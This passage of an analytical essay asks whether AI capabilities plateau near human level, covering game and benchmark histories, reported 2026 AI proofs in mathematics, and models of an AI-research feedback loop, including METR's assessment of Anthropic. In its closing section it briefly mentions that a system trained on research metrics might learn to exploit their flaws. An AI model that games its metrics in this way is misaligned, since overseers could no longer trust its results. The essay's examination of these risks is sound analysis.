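Landgrebe and Smith support the fourth step by pointing out that a complex system's behaviour depends on its long history, and that averaging over many observations loses important information. They conclude, for example, that no sample of human conversation could adequately train a machine to master language.

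Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, rejects several of these steps. He distinguishes emulating a system, or copying how it works in detail, from simulating it, or producing the same results. AI only needs to simulate human intelligence, as when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without anyone modelling Lee's brain. It also does not have to match any particular person, since human abilities cover a wide range.

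He also questions Landgrebe and Smith's demand that the reliability of self-driving cars be mathematically provable, since that of human drivers is not. A car that causes fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough. Finally, they argue only that no *known* kind of mathematical model would work. To show that human-level AI is impossible, they would also have to rule out methods not yet invented.

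Later results have made Landgrebe and Smith's position harder to defend. They describe mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI. The systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested learned language from samples of human text and changed more minds in open conversation than champion debaters did. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that real mastery involves more than this, but then they would need to name a task that shows the difference.

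In 2024, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued mathematically that building human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the work grows far too quickly to be practical. They imagine an engineer who has a large sample of how people behave in different situations and wants to use machine learning to find a program that behaves similarly, at least noticeably better than chance. They prove that no efficient method can always find such a program, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

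The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof covers patterns of behaviour that could be almost arbitrarily complicated, including some that resemble a secret code. Human behaviour is one particular, highly structured pattern, and a learning method may be well suited to it. This objection seems decisive to me, because language models already predict what people write far better than chance.

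Even if van Rooij and colleagues were right about human behaviour, their theorem would apply only to learning to imitate people. It would not rule out a system surpassing people at a task by learning from results, as AlphaGo Zero did.

### Doubts about speed

Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. For instance, a company still has to reorganise its work around a new tool, however capable the tool is.

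In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues called advanced AI transformative and said they take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research. They used medicine as an example of what could still slow AI's effects. AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials continue to take years. They think too many people end the discussion there instead of asking how trials could become faster. No one can shorten the part of the delay that comes from biology, but people could change the rules and procedures that also slow trials.

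The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) makes a similar distinction in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He doubts that AI will soon automate its own development, quickly become superintelligent and then transform the world within a few years. His doubts concern the speed and scale of these changes, and he sees no mysterious human ability that machines could never reproduce. He expects progress to be slower and more uneven than enthusiasts do, but admits that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive. Sceptics must therefore accept that the enthusiasts might be right about the timing too.

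## What happened in fields where AI reached human level

If AI levels off near human ability, then in fields where machines reached that level long ago, programs should have improved quickly until they matched the best people, then slowed down and stayed close to them. AI Impacts (2020), a group that studies the future of AI, dated the main steps in AI's progress in several games and in image recognition.

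### Games and image recognition

| Field | Time to cross the human range | Progress after that |
|---|---|---|
| Draughts (checkers) | About 38 years, from beginner level around 1956 to superhuman in 1994 | 13 years, ending in perfect play in 2007 |
| Chess | About 40 years, from the first complete programs in the late 1950s to Deep Blue's win over Garry Kasparov in 1997 | Still continuing |
| Go | More than 30 years, from beginner level before 1987 to superhuman in 2017 | At least 3 years |
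| Image recognition | 3 years, from untrained to trained human level | At least 5 years |

The chess dates are well-known history, and the rest come from AI Impacts, which measured each field differently. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies on games against people. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) uses the human ranking system, which runs from 30 kyu for beginners to 9 dan for the best professionals. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses a large collection of labelled photographs. A person or program makes five guesses about each photograph and is right if any guess matches the label. The figures for Go and images are minimums because the studies ended in 2020.

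Machines improved past the top of the human range in all of these fields. Their progress slowed at that level in some fields but not in others.

Chess programs improved somewhat more slowly after they reached human level. Mac Hack, the first program to enter human tournaments, had a rating of about 1,500 in 1967. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, who was rated about 2,800, in 1997, so programs had gained roughly 43 points a year. The best programs now have ratings of about 3,600, a gain of 28 points a year since 1997. With an 800-point lead, a program would be expected to score 99 out of 100 against a player of Kasparov's strength. However, the recent ratings come from games between programs, so they are only loosely comparable with human ratings.

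Progress in image recognition slowed more. In an annual contest to label photographs, the best program's error rate fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 3.6% in 2015, halving about every 17 months. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy got 5.1% wrong when he tested himself after practising. By 2020 the best program's error rate was about 1.3%, so it had halved only about every 41 months since passing his. This looks like a soft ceiling, but the test may explain part of the slowdown, because some of its labels are wrong or debatable and greater intelligence wouldn't help a program match a wrong label.

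Go shows no such slowdown near human level, since AlphaGo Zero went through the human range without a plateau.

Draughts fits the convergence claim best. Marion Tinsley, the strongest human player, lost fewer than ten games in more than 40 years, so a program could play only slightly better than he did. By 2007 researchers had proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and no program can improve on that. A person can therefore come close to the limit of a simple game. In chess and Go, programs turned out to be able to play far better than the best humans, and nobody could have measured how much better before programs did so.

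The record of dates also has gaps. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project inspired by AI Impacts, set out to measure how long machines took to progress from the worst human performance to the average and beyond. It gave up much of this plan, partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts.

### Mathematics catches up

Mathematics is a better test than games because it has no fixed board and its hardest problems have occupied thousands of experts. In 2025 a team including the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have reached any one of the results in a few months. Someone who expected AI to level off near the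 best experts could reasonably have cited these results.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems worth a million dollars each. People had solved only one of the seven before (Scientific American, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The prize rules allow an outside force on the fluid if the force is also smooth (Quanta Magazine). OpenAI's model proved that such a blowup can happen.

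On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution, as Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Their proof needs no outside force.

The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. If the hypothesis holds, the standard estimate of that count is off by less than 1.1 million, and a similar limit on the error applies to numbers of any size.

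The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code states the right theorem, compiles, and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept it. Mathematicians do not yet understand the proof. Written versions run to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026).

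Four days later, OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan under fixed constraints, such as the cheapest diet that meets every nutritional requirement. The researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them the two big open problems in optimization in "The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!" (November 2026). One result is an algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps grows moderately with the number of variables and constraints, regardless of how many digits the numbers have. For the other problem, mathematicians had hoped that a fairly short path along the edges always joins any two corners of the many-dimensional shapes that such constraints define, but OpenAI's model found that this is false.

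### How much people contributed

Human involvement varied widely. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours. But Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already laid groundwork by spending several years constructing blowups with an outside force, and Buckmaster and Alpöge built on their work. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished research, which OpenAI denies.

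The Riemann proof needed much more human guidance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says he chose which two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them. Claude then supplied steps that astonished him and, he says, "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so there is reason for some caution about how he divides the credit. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also concludes that the result seems to have required his expertise, unlike other recent AI results.

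The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. An earlier attempt gives his argument some support. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August a staff member simply asked an unreleased version of Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis, and it failed. But Claude had improved by November, and nobody has reported giving the later version the same problem without an expert.

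Other results depended much less on guidance. Torres reports that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. One of OpenAI's October papers proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts have since worked through the proof, and in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), one mathematician called its implications "staggering". In May, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers observed that the disproof used difficult mathematics that people had developed, but he thought that no human should get credit for the solution. Human mathematicians rely on earlier work in the same way.

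### What an unsolved problem can show

An AI that solves an open problem has done better on it than every person who tried, including specialists who spent their careers on it. If AI could never exceed the best human mathematicians, it should not be producing proofs that they sought for decades without finding.

However, an AI can solve an open problem without being better than experts at mathematics overall. Suppose experts have solved 900 problems out of 1,000. An AI that could also solve 900, with no correlation between its successes and theirs, would solve about 90 of the 100 that the experts had not. Each of those solutions would look superhuman. The AI would also fail on about 90 problems that the experts had solved, but few people would write about those failures.

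The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection than most problems, because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of very advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, makes this argument in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He says that one could previously have suspected that the famous problems AI solved just happened to suit it. Alpöge's role weakens the argument about what AI can do alone, but not about what people and AI can do together.

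The same problem also offers a rare way to measure the pace of progress. The hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. By 1974, mathematicians had proved that at least a third of them do, and by 2020 they had raised this to about 41.6%. Claude raised it to 67.2% during its failed attempt in August 2026, and the November proof raised it to 100%. People took 46 years to add about 8 percentage points, while AI, in the end with expert guidance, added the remaining 58 in a few months. If there were a soft ceiling at the level of the best mathematicians, progress would have slowed instead.

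### Physics calculations

Famous proofs are exceptional. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) covers more ordinary research, with 50 unpublished problems collected from experts across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring areas much longer. One problem is to repeat in four dimensions a black hole calculation that physicists had already done in five. An AI has to find the earlier paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them. Solving the problem took a co-author of the earlier paper about a day.

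OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right when it could search the web and run programs. Its run cost $116, or $2.33 a problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. The weakest of the five systems, the open-weight model GLM 5.3, got 21. Without web search, Astra and Opus each got 46, which suggests they had memorised much of the literature. Each system attempted each problem only once, so small differences mean little.

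No physicists took the test under the same conditions, so there is no human score to compare with 49. But Chandra and colleagues first marked several of Astra's other answers wrong, then discovered that the errors were in the experts' reference solutions. They think some models may already surpass the best researchers at concrete calculations.

The problems all extend known results with known techniques. Physicists also have to decide which questions are worth asking, turn them into calculations, and find a simpler but still interesting question when the first one proves too hard. In the researchers' experience, current AI is not good at changing direction, and the new problems it suggests focus on details that people find dull. AI had not produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October 2026. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they are reporting impressions rather than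 measurements, but these impressions suggest that AI is above human level at some of a physicist's tasks and below it at others.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

Models also make mistakes on questions that look trivial. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and at least three out of four people got it right with nothing more than pen and paper. They then wrote three close variants of each of the 136 remaining questions, making 544 in total.

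Open problems in mathematics are ones people have failed to solve, so comparing people and models on them favours the models. The exam favours people, because its questions are ones that models failed and people mostly passed. It is still informative about newer models, because 16 of the 18 models tested came out after the questions were ready.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then asked how often a model would answer a question and all three of its variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure the five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

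Even a model that was right 99% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would meet this requirement of 16 right answers only 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶). On the 136 original questions, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' scores for a single try. Nobody tested people on 16 answers in a row. If their errors were also random, they would get all 16 right only 21% of the time, though real errors probably cluster on particular questions. The exam therefore shows that models are less reliable than their headline scores suggest, but not that they are less reliable than people.

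It provides stronger evidence that people and models make different mistakes. Among all the candidate questions, people did worst on mathematics and logic and best on questions about pictures, while the models showed the reverse pattern. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, especially misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency score by 42 points on mathematical questions but by only 3 on visual ones.

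Models show similar weaknesses on other tests. For 62% of the counting questions in *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of basic visual abilities, none of the first eight models tested found the answer in any of three attempts. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a much larger gap between people and models on tasks that require looking around an image, such as counting its separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models scored 10.6%. Developers have replaced those models since July, when they were tested, but the new ones could score much higher and still be below human level.

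At least one model has scored higher than people on some visual questions. *FlowBench* (2026) includes questions about which objects are closest to each other and how many lie within a certain distance after something in the scene moves. GPT-6 Astra got 94% of the first kind and 86% of the second right, while people got 87% and 71%. People's mistakes came mainly from failing to update their picture of the scene. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different selections of questions.

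### The verdict by field

| Field | Human standard | AI by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Draughts, chess and Go | Best players | Far above in chess and Go, perfect in draughts |
| Proving theorems | Everyone who had tried | Above on some famous problems, with varying amounts of human help |
| Physics calculations | World experts | Level or above |
| Choosing physics problems | Working physicists | Below, in experts' impression |
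| Persuasion by text | Elite debaters | Above, or level when slowed to human pace |
| Forecasting | Superforecasters and professionals | About level |
| Simple everyday questions | One person, one try | Above for the best models |
| Looking around an image | Ordinary people | Far below in July 2026 |

The claim of a hard ceiling is false in several of these fields. Mathematics is stronger evidence against it than games are, because progress in mathematics has always depended on new ideas, whereas a defender of the ceiling could say that games reward calculation more than thought. Someone could still defend a hard ceiling on choosing good questions, or on judgement in business and politics, but would have to explain why it applies there when it did not apply to proofs.

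Progress slowed after AI reached human level in chess and image recognition, but sped up in mathematics. In forecasting, it is too early to tell. A soft ceiling may therefore exist in some fields, and its height may depend on the task. AI has little room to do better than a careful person at labeling images, but seems to have a great deal of room in mathematics.

The claim that AI as a whole will level off near human ability is harder to test, because an average over all tasks depends on how much weight each one gets. AI would seem to have passed human level if most of the weight went to mathematics and programming, but to fall short of it if most went to seeing and handling objects. There is no evidence that either average has stopped rising. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, has begun to test tasks that need judgement, which should make the claim easier to assess.

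### Which fields people study

The table also depends on which fields researchers could measure. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists studies of chess, Go, draughts, StarCraft and diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs. These fields have clear scores, because each game has a winner and each photograph has a diagnosis to check the machine's answer against. Researchers need clear scores to tell when a machine passed people. Developers can use the same scores to train the machine, so AI tends to learn fastest in the fields that are easiest to study.

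Suppose there are 100 fields, of which 30 have clear scores. AI surpasses the best people in 24 of those 30, but in only 7 of the other 70. Someone who studied only the fields with clear scores would conclude that AI surpasses the best people in 80% of fields, when the real figure is 31%.

Tests such as *Humanity's Last Exam* have the opposite bias, because their designers look for questions that models get wrong. Averaging the two kinds of evidence would not cancel the biases, since nobody knows how large either bias is. Researchers could avoid both by drawing tasks at random from what people do at work and at home, before seeing how AI performs on them. They would then have to test people and machines under the same conditions every year. For many of these tasks, such as raising a child or running a small business, they would first have to agree on what counts as doing well.

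## AI that speeds up AI research

Unlike AI that is good at research in other fields, AI that is good at AI research could speed up progress in every field. Developers improve AI partly by using more computing power and partly by finding better algorithms and training data. If AI systems could find these better algorithms and data, each generation could help build a better successor, which could then do more research. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that this loop could keep accelerating AI progress even without additional computer chips.

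In September 2026, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. This possibility matters for the convergence claim because AI would not have to be smarter than people to start such an explosion. A system as good as an ordinary AI researcher might be enough if its owners could run thousands of copies.

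### The feedback model

Two opposing effects determine whether the loop speeds up or fades. Better software can do more research, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Davidson combines these effects in a single number, r, which is how many times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose E is all the research effort so far, starting at 1, and S is software quality:

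S = E^r

If AI does all the research and software that is twice as good does twice as much of it, effort grows at rate S:

dE/dt = S

One unit of time is how long the original software would need to repeat all the research done before the start. The solution is S = e^t if r is exactly 1, and otherwise

S = (1 + (1 − r)t)^(r/(1 − r))

| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
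| 1 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 21 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 20 | 244 |
| 4 | 10 | 55 | 15,600 |
| 5 | 16 | 148 | Infinite |

An example with r = 1.2 shows where the infinity comes from. The first doubling of effort takes about 0.65 units of time and makes the software 2^1.2, or 2.3, times as good. The next doubling requires twice as much effort, but the software now works 2.3 times as fast, so this doubling takes 87% as long. Each later doubling also takes 87% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take a total of 0.65/(1 − 0.87) = 5 units of time. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

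No real system would become infinitely good. The model assumes that AI does all the research from the start, that nobody waits for experiments or training runs, and that r never changes. It also assumes that the supply of chips stays fixed, yet a shortage of them never slows the work. Genewein and colleagues expect various kinds of friction to bend such a curve into an S shape long before it reaches infinity, though nobody knows when.

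Even so, if r is above 1, the loop could carry AI well past human level before anything stopped it. If r is below 1, the loop fades, meaning each doubling takes longer than the last, but software keeps improving. With r at 0.8, for example, it would be 81 times as good at time 10. The model could therefore produce something like a soft ceiling, but nothing in it would put that ceiling near human level.

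Small errors in r can also make the model's forecast badly wrong. At time 4, software is 21 times as good if r is 0.9 and 276 times as good if r is 1.1, and few quantities in economics are known precisely enough to tell those two values apart.

### Estimating r

Economists break r into two parts, as the Google DeepMind report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains:

r = λ/β

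Here λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. If β is 0.5, each doubling of software quality cuts the pace by about 30%. With these values, r is again 1.2.

When software and research effort have both grown at steady rates for a long time, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if software quality doubled 15 times while research effort doubled 14 times, r would be 15/14, or about 1.07. If the true number of software doublings were 10% lower, r would be about 0.96 and the loop would fade.

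The evidence so far is not precise enough to tell these cases apart. The Google DeepMind report relies on a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues, the most detailed yet on the returns to software research, and concludes that r may be above 1 but the evidence is not conclusive. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* likewise finds the evidence for high returns suggestive but very uncertain, because the data are weak and the models are badly specified.

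There are two reasons to distrust the existing estimates of r. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), these estimates measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can use the trained model. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, which makes it hard to tell how much of the progress came from better software.

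Nor is r the whole story. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three numbers:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capabilities) × (response of AI capabilities to better algorithms) > 1

The simple model sets the last two numbers to 1. Suppose the return to research, r, is 1.2, but a 1% gain in capabilities raises total research effort by only 0.5%, because research still depends heavily on people and experiments. The product is then 0.6, so the loop can't sustain itself yet, even though r is above 1. As AI takes over more of the research, the product could rise.

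*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a follow-up to Eth and Davidson's paper, tries to estimate the outcome despite these problems. It gives about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) now grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow a thousandfold in three years and ten-billionfold in ten.

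### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026, the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, is the best public evidence so far on whether the loop has started.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's eleven-week investigation at Anthropic, which took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

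The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, and Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models score too high on them to be told apart.

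METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at the company saw "signs of life".

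Outsiders cannot check much of this, so the 80% figure rests largely on METR's judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers, which is a sensible reason.

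The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's internal models made it much harder to attribute the change to a single jump when the company introduced Claude Mythos, as someone who saw only the public models could have done.

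### From a twofold speed-up to a tenfold gain in labour

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from better algorithms, which researchers develop, and from more training compute, whose growth did not speed up. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total to four units would require three from algorithms, so they would have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms already accounted for two-thirds of progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it came from AI.

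Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important:

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, making this pace 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so that multiple has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore puts today's figure at perhaps ten, and stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower.

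A tenfold gain in this sense increases output more than having ten times as many staff, because ten people rarely do ten times the work of one. It is as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which is surprisingly close to that figure.

But self-reports are easy to inflate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used the same strict definition and described even a fourfold gain as very unlikely for the models it discussed. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but the company wrote in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

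The calculation is also sensitive to labour's exponent, which the square root sets at 0.5. Greenblatt uses a model in which the pace is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so labour must grow by a factor of about 3.5 to 7.4. If labour's exponent were 0.3, the factor would be 10 to 39.

Karthik Tadepalli questions the assumption that experiment compute did not grow faster. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had good reason to give them more compute for their experiments. Counting this increase would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half, according to *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026). METR's finding about training compute does not settle whether experiment compute grew faster, because a company can expand its experiments without speeding up the growth of its main training runs.

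### What the speed-up says about the loop

Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson is more cautious, though generally sympathetic to the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson now expects AI to take over AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress will keep accelerating after that.

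Davidson divides the loop into three links. The link from better AI to more research labour looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, because a moderate improvement in the models came with a large gain in labour. The link from more labour to more total research looks somewhat stronger, because a shortage of computing power has not yet prevented a twofold speed-up. The link from more research to better AI looks slightly stronger, because some recent progress, including gains from reinforcement learning, seems to have come from improvements easier to find than expected.

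Davidson argues that anyone who accepts the speed-up has to raise their estimate of at least one link, so people who doubt that AI caused it should conclude that research produces more progress than they thought. The argument holds only if nothing outside the loop explains the speed-up. If Tadepalli is right that much of it came from additional chips, all three links could be about as strong as people previously believed.

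Even if the feedback loop fades, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast. AI would then pass human level sooner, but without an intelligence explosion.

### Limited computing power

Researchers have to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers with no computers to run experiments on would achieve little. How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace computing power. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour and compute start out equally important, a standard formula is

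research = (½ · labour^ρ + ½ · compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root in Cotra's calculation. The table shows what happens if labour grows while compute stays fixed.

| σ | Research with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |
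| 0.75 | 2.5 times | 6 times | 8 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Almost 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |

If labour was the cause, METR's result is hard to reconcile with the bottom row. But a tenfold gain in labour would make research 2.5 times as fast if σ is 0.75 and 3.2 times as fast if σ is 1, a difference too small to detect in the available data. The speed-up would end at a factor of eight if σ is 0.75, but could continue indefinitely if σ is 1. Davidson therefore still thinks computing power could become a bottleneck later.

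Direct estimates of σ do not help much. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fits two models to data from AI companies. In the baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so the loop could accelerate on a fixed supply of chips. The other model accounts for the need for larger experiments as the leading systems grow, and puts σ close to zero. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

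AI researchers may be able to partly make up for a limited supply of chips. Eth and Davidson's main reply to the objection is that better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for experiments and training runs. If an algorithm halves the computation an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many. AI researchers might also get better at predicting large-scale results from small tests, or concentrate on ideas that need few experiments. But Davidson mentions that some algorithms may show their advantages only at a very large scale, in which case more thinking could not replace the chips needed to test them.

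Training is another delay, because building a leading system from scratch takes months. If each turn of the loop required a three-month training run, there could be only four turns a year, however fast the AI researchers thought. Developers can avoid some of the wait by improving a model they have already trained, and more efficient algorithms could shorten the runs.

METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible ones. Such a bottleneck would limit how fast AI improves rather than the level it can reach. Research that stayed eight times as fast would still produce much better AI than research at the old pace.

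### Ideas that get harder to find

The writer Ramez Naam doubts that the loop could sustain itself even with full automation. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam argues that developers have needed exponentially more resources to maintain the pace of progress because ideas get harder to find, so better AI might be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. Naam calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself.

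Naam wrote this in September, before METR's assessment, and argued in part that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. A twofold speed-up weakens that argument but does not refute the calculation, because a loop can speed up progress considerably without sustaining itself. Naam argues against a sudden explosion, but does not suggest that AI will stop near human level. Naam expects AI to keep improving incredibly rapidly by the standards of almost any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

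The philosopher David Thorstad, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, argued in 2024 that sustained hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time, is a strong assumption. In the simple model, r has to stay above 1 through every doubling, and software needs about 14 doublings to become 15,600 times as good. From past data, we can at best learn what r was over the range that researchers have already covered.

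Suppose r starts at 1.2 but falls by 0.02 each time software quality doubles. It drops to 1 after ten doublings, and from then on progress slows. But by then, software is about a thousand times as good as it was at the start. So Thorstad's objection is strong against predictions of unlimited growth, but weaker against the prediction that AI will go far beyond us.

### Whether AI can do the whole job

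All these calculations assume that AI can eventually do every part of AI research, including choosing what to work on. A commenter, Cindy Wu, challenged this assumption in reply to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had argued that AI research is easy to check. Wu said that most of the difficulty lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can improve without cheating.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that good measures already exist. Developers can check how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also commissioned a study of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better ways to filter text and generate artificial text,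 which machine learning researchers can develop without being experts in other subjects.

Patel is probably right that much of AI research is easier to check than, say, business strategy. But the measures he mentions might not identify a promising new direction until someone had spent months on it, and a system trained to score well on them might learn to exploit their flaws. The expert reviewers who rejected AI-written papers in the experiment by Kapoor and colleagues were judging this kind of open-ended research. If people still had to choose the research directions, they would become the bottleneck as everything else got faster.

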